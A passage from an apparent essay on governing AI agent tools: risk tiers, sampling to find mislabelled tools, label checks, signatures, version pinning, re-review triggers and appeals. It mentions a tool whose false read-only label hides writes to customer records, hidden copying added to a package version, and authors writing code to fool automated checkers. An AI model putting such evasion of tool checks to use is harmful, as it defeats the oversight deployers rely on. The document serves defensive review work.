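The shortage of expertise is less serious for most agent tools. A competent programmer who didn't design the tool can still find out whether a lookup overwrites an email address. Judging the harm is harder for an outsider, who may not know that the shop sends order details to that address. The shop could ask an outsider to check what the tool does and have one of its own employees judge the consequences, preferably someone whose work isn't delayed by approvals.

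Delay is the easiest of these drawbacks to reduce. Under the U.S. Code, the FAA can let a manufacturer appoint a representative provisionally for up to 30 days while the agency considers the application, if the company has systems to keep that person's decisions reliable. Similarly, a shop could put a new tool in the highest risk tier that still permits use, with an employee approving every call, until a reviewer has checked the tool's label. The agent could start work at once, and an error in the label would do less damage in the meantime.

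Borderline tools can take up a lot of a reviewer's time. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes safety buffers for ratings of advanced AI systems, so that uncertain cases don't end up in too low a tier. The buffer would be wider where measurements are less accurate and where the possible harm is greater. Suppose the shop puts tools that could lose up to $50 per call in its low tier, but its estimates can be $10 too low. It could set the cut-off for estimated losses at $40. Some harmless tools would then need more approvals, but reviewers wouldn't have to settle whether the true figure was $48 or $52.

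### How many low-tier tools should someone check?

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 tools in its lowest tier and 2% of them, or 20, belong in a higher one. A reviewer picks 50 at random and examines each properly. The chance that all 50 are correctly rated is about 0.98^50, so the chance of finding at least one error is:

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

A larger sample makes it more likely that the reviewer will learn there is a problem, but it leaves most of the wrong tiers in place:

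| Tools checked at random | Chance of finding at least one wrong tier | Average number found | Average number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 1 | 19 |
| 100 | 87% | 2 | 18 |
| 150 | 95% | 3 | 17 |
| 300 | 99.8% | 6 | 14 |

Finding no errors in a sample of 50 tools is weak evidence that the error rate is low. If 5.8% of the tools had the wrong tier (58 in 1,000), a sample of 50 would still contain no errors about one time in 20. To be equally confident that the rate is below 2%, the reviewer would need to check about 150 tools and find no errors.

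These figures also assume that the reviewer recognises every wrong tier. If the reviewer caught only 83% of them, the rate estimated earlier for Shi and colleagues' code checker, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 50 would drop from 64% to 57%. A reviewer who only reread the descriptions would miss any error that can't be detected from them, however large the sample.

A targeted sample finds more errors than a random one. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 tools show a warning sign, such as an input that a read-only tool shouldn't need, and 12 of the 20 wrong tiers are among them. Checking 50 of those 100 would uncover six errors on average, compared with one from a random sample of 50. But it would miss the eight errors among the other 900 tools. The reviewer should therefore still check some tools at random, partly to learn whether a common kind of mistake occurs in tools without warning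 signs.

Errors tend to cluster on particular servers, so a reviewer who finds one error can also look for others on the same server. Suppose the 1,000 tools come from 50 servers with 20 tools each, and two servers each have ten wrong labels. The reviewer checks one random tool per server and, after finding an error, checks the other 19 tools on that server.

Each of the two bad servers has a 50% chance of being caught, so the reviewer finds at least one 75% of the time. On average, the reviewer examines 69 tools and finds ten errors. A random sample of 69 tools, with no follow-up, would contain one or two. The advantage would be smaller if errors were more evenly spread, but following up takes little work, and the reviewer does it only after finding an error.

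### Five ways to check a tool

The table compares what each method could reveal about the shop's lookup tool.

| Method | Independence | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directory review | Separate from the author, but the directory benefits from a large catalogue | The unexplained email field, or the changed record if a tester looks | Many tools get only an automatic scan |
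| Deployer's own review | Separate from the author, but the deployer wants fewer prompts | The changed record, and what it means for customers | Every deployer repeats the work, and small ones may lack the skills |
| Outside audit | Separate from both, though one of them usually pays | The changed record, and flaws in the shop's own reasoning | Expensive, and out of date after the next change |
| Automated comparison of label and code | Depends on who runs the software and who built it | The instruction in the code that writes the new address | Needs the source code |
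| Run-time observation | Strong if the record comes from a system the author doesn't control | The write itself | Reveals only behaviour that actually occurs |

A directory can review a tool once for all the deployers that use it, but it may choose the wrong tools to examine. Anthropic, for example, picks connectors for functional tests by usefulness rather than risk, so it may test the wrong ones. Its checklist also requires each tool to respond successfully to valid inputs, which the lookup tool would do.

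An outside auditor has less reason than the tool's author or the shop to prefer a low tier, but still needs clients. Caputo and colleagues warn that audited organisations may gain too much influence over their auditors, and that audits reduce corner-cutting but don't eliminate it. For a shop with three tools, an audit may also cost more than approving every lookup by hand. An audit makes more sense for a directory or a large company that can reuse the result.

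Automated comparison is the only one of these methods that can cover all 1,000 tools in the sampling example with little effort, provided the source code is available. If a checker judged labels as well as Shi and colleagues' checker judged descriptions, it would find about 17 of the 20 wrong tiers and wrongly flag about five other tools. A person could then examine about 22 flagged tools instead of 50 chosen at random. This large gain may shrink once dishonest authors learn to write code that the checker misreads.

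Run-time observation can also cover remote tools whose code is private, as long as they act on systems the deployer can see. The shop could run a lookup against a test customer and compare the database record before and after. The comparison will reveal an overwritten email address only if the tester enters a different address from the one on the record. Otherwise the tool replaces the address with an identical one and the record looks unchanged.

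Even good test inputs can miss rare behaviour. If a tool misbehaved in one call out of 1,000, then 100 test calls would have about a 10% chance of revealing it. Monitoring live calls would eventually cover more cases, but by then the tool might already have changed a real customer's record, unless the shop had given it a read-only database account.

### Registries, signatures and pinned versions

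Stacklok (2026), which runs a curated registry of MCP servers, proposes to check tool annotations for its customers. It would examine each server's source code and accept a read-only annotation only if the tool provably writes nothing to outside systems. Deployers could then let read-only tools from the registry run unattended and treat tools from elsewhere with caution.

It isn't clear how much of this checking Stacklok has done. Its post calls the check "the natural next step", but the Q&A below it describes the annotations in the registry as already verified against source code. The post also gives no error rate. A deployer would need to know which tools the company has checked, and how, before relying on its labels.

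Stacklok says it checks where a server's software comes from by examining the package, looking for digital signatures and confirming that the package was built from the expected source code. This can expose an impostor or an altered package, but it can't show that a label is true. If the lookup tool's author signed its false read-only label, the signature would prove only who made the claim and that nobody had changed it since.

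A signature from an independent reviewer would be more useful, provided it covered the reviewer's finding as well as the label. The reviewer could sign a short statement that identifies the exact version of the code, the test and the result. Another deployer could then see whether the reviewer had looked for changes to customer records or had only confirmed that the tool worked.

Version pinning keeps such a statement tied to the code it describes. A deployer who had pinned `postmark-mcp` to version 1.0.15 would have avoided the hidden copying that Postmark says was added in 1.0.16. Pinning also delays security fixes, so someone has to review new versions promptly. Pinning doesn't keep the code on a remote server from changing, so there the deployer needs repeated tests or an agreement with the operator instead.

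### When should a tier be reviewed again?

Several events can make an earlier review out of date:

- **The tool changes.** New code, inputs or permissions can add effects that the reviewer never examined.
- **The deployment changes.** The shop starts selling laptops, raises its refund limit or gives the agent another tool.
- **The threat changes.** Attackers find a new way to plant instructions, even though the tool and the shop are the same.
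- **Something goes wrong.** A customer reports a changed address, or a reviewer finds an error elsewhere on the same server.
- **The review expires.** The date set at the last review has passed.

The hardest decision is often whether a change is big enough to matter. ISO (2018) lets carmakers adapt the safety process to the size of a change, so they don't have to start again for a small one. But the impact analysis, in which engineers assess the change, needs an I3 review, just as the hazard analysis does. Under a rule like this, Boeing would have needed someone outside the project to agree with its decision not to redo the MCAS safety assessment.

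The shop can apply the same principle without reviewing every corrected typo. Software could compare the old and new definitions and code, and send a reviewer any change that affects inputs, permissions, network connections or instructions that write data. The developer who made the change shouldn't be able to exempt it from review by calling it minor.

Expiry dates work only if something happens when they pass. In the most mature arrangement that AWS describes, software automatically removes expired tools and servers from the registry, and other software looks for settings that no longer match the approved ones. But if a reviewer is on holiday, automatic removal could stop the shop from answering customers. Moving an expired tool to a tier that requires approval would be less disruptive and would still give someone a reason to finish the review.

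### Who can appeal, and who can overrule?

Appeals can skew ratings if only one side uses them. Suppose a directory rates 20 tools too high and 20 too low. Tool authors successfully appeal half of the high ratings, since these make their products more annoying to use, but nobody appeals the low ones. The directory then has 10 tools rated too high and 20 rated too low, so most of the remaining errors understate the risk, even though every appeal was justified.

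The 2020 aviation law avoids part of this problem. Section 110 lets FAA employees who work on certification, as well as manufacturers, appeal the agency's certification decisions. An FAA engineer who thinks the agency has accepted too low a rating therefore has a formal way to object.

Deployers, users and security researchers are the people most likely to notice when a tool is rated too low. A directory could let any of them challenge a rating if they supply a test that others can repeat. For the lookup tool, a customer's record before and after one lookup would be enough. Requiring such evidence would make it harder for a competitor to burden a rival's tool with baseless complaints.

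The directory would still need a deadline for the appeal and someone other than the original reviewer to decide it. It would also have to choose which tier applies in the meantime. Using the higher of the two disputed tiers would mean some extra prompts if the complaint is wrong, while the lower one could leave a harmful tool running unattended for weeks.

As the deployer, the shop can require approval for the lookup tool without waiting for the tool's author or the directory to change its tier, because the shop's own settings control what its agent may do. Lowering a tier calls for more caution. Any employee could be allowed to raise a tier after noticing a problem, but an employee who is tired of approving lookups shouldn't be able to lower one alone. In a business with only a few staff, the second opinion may have to come from the owner or someone outside.
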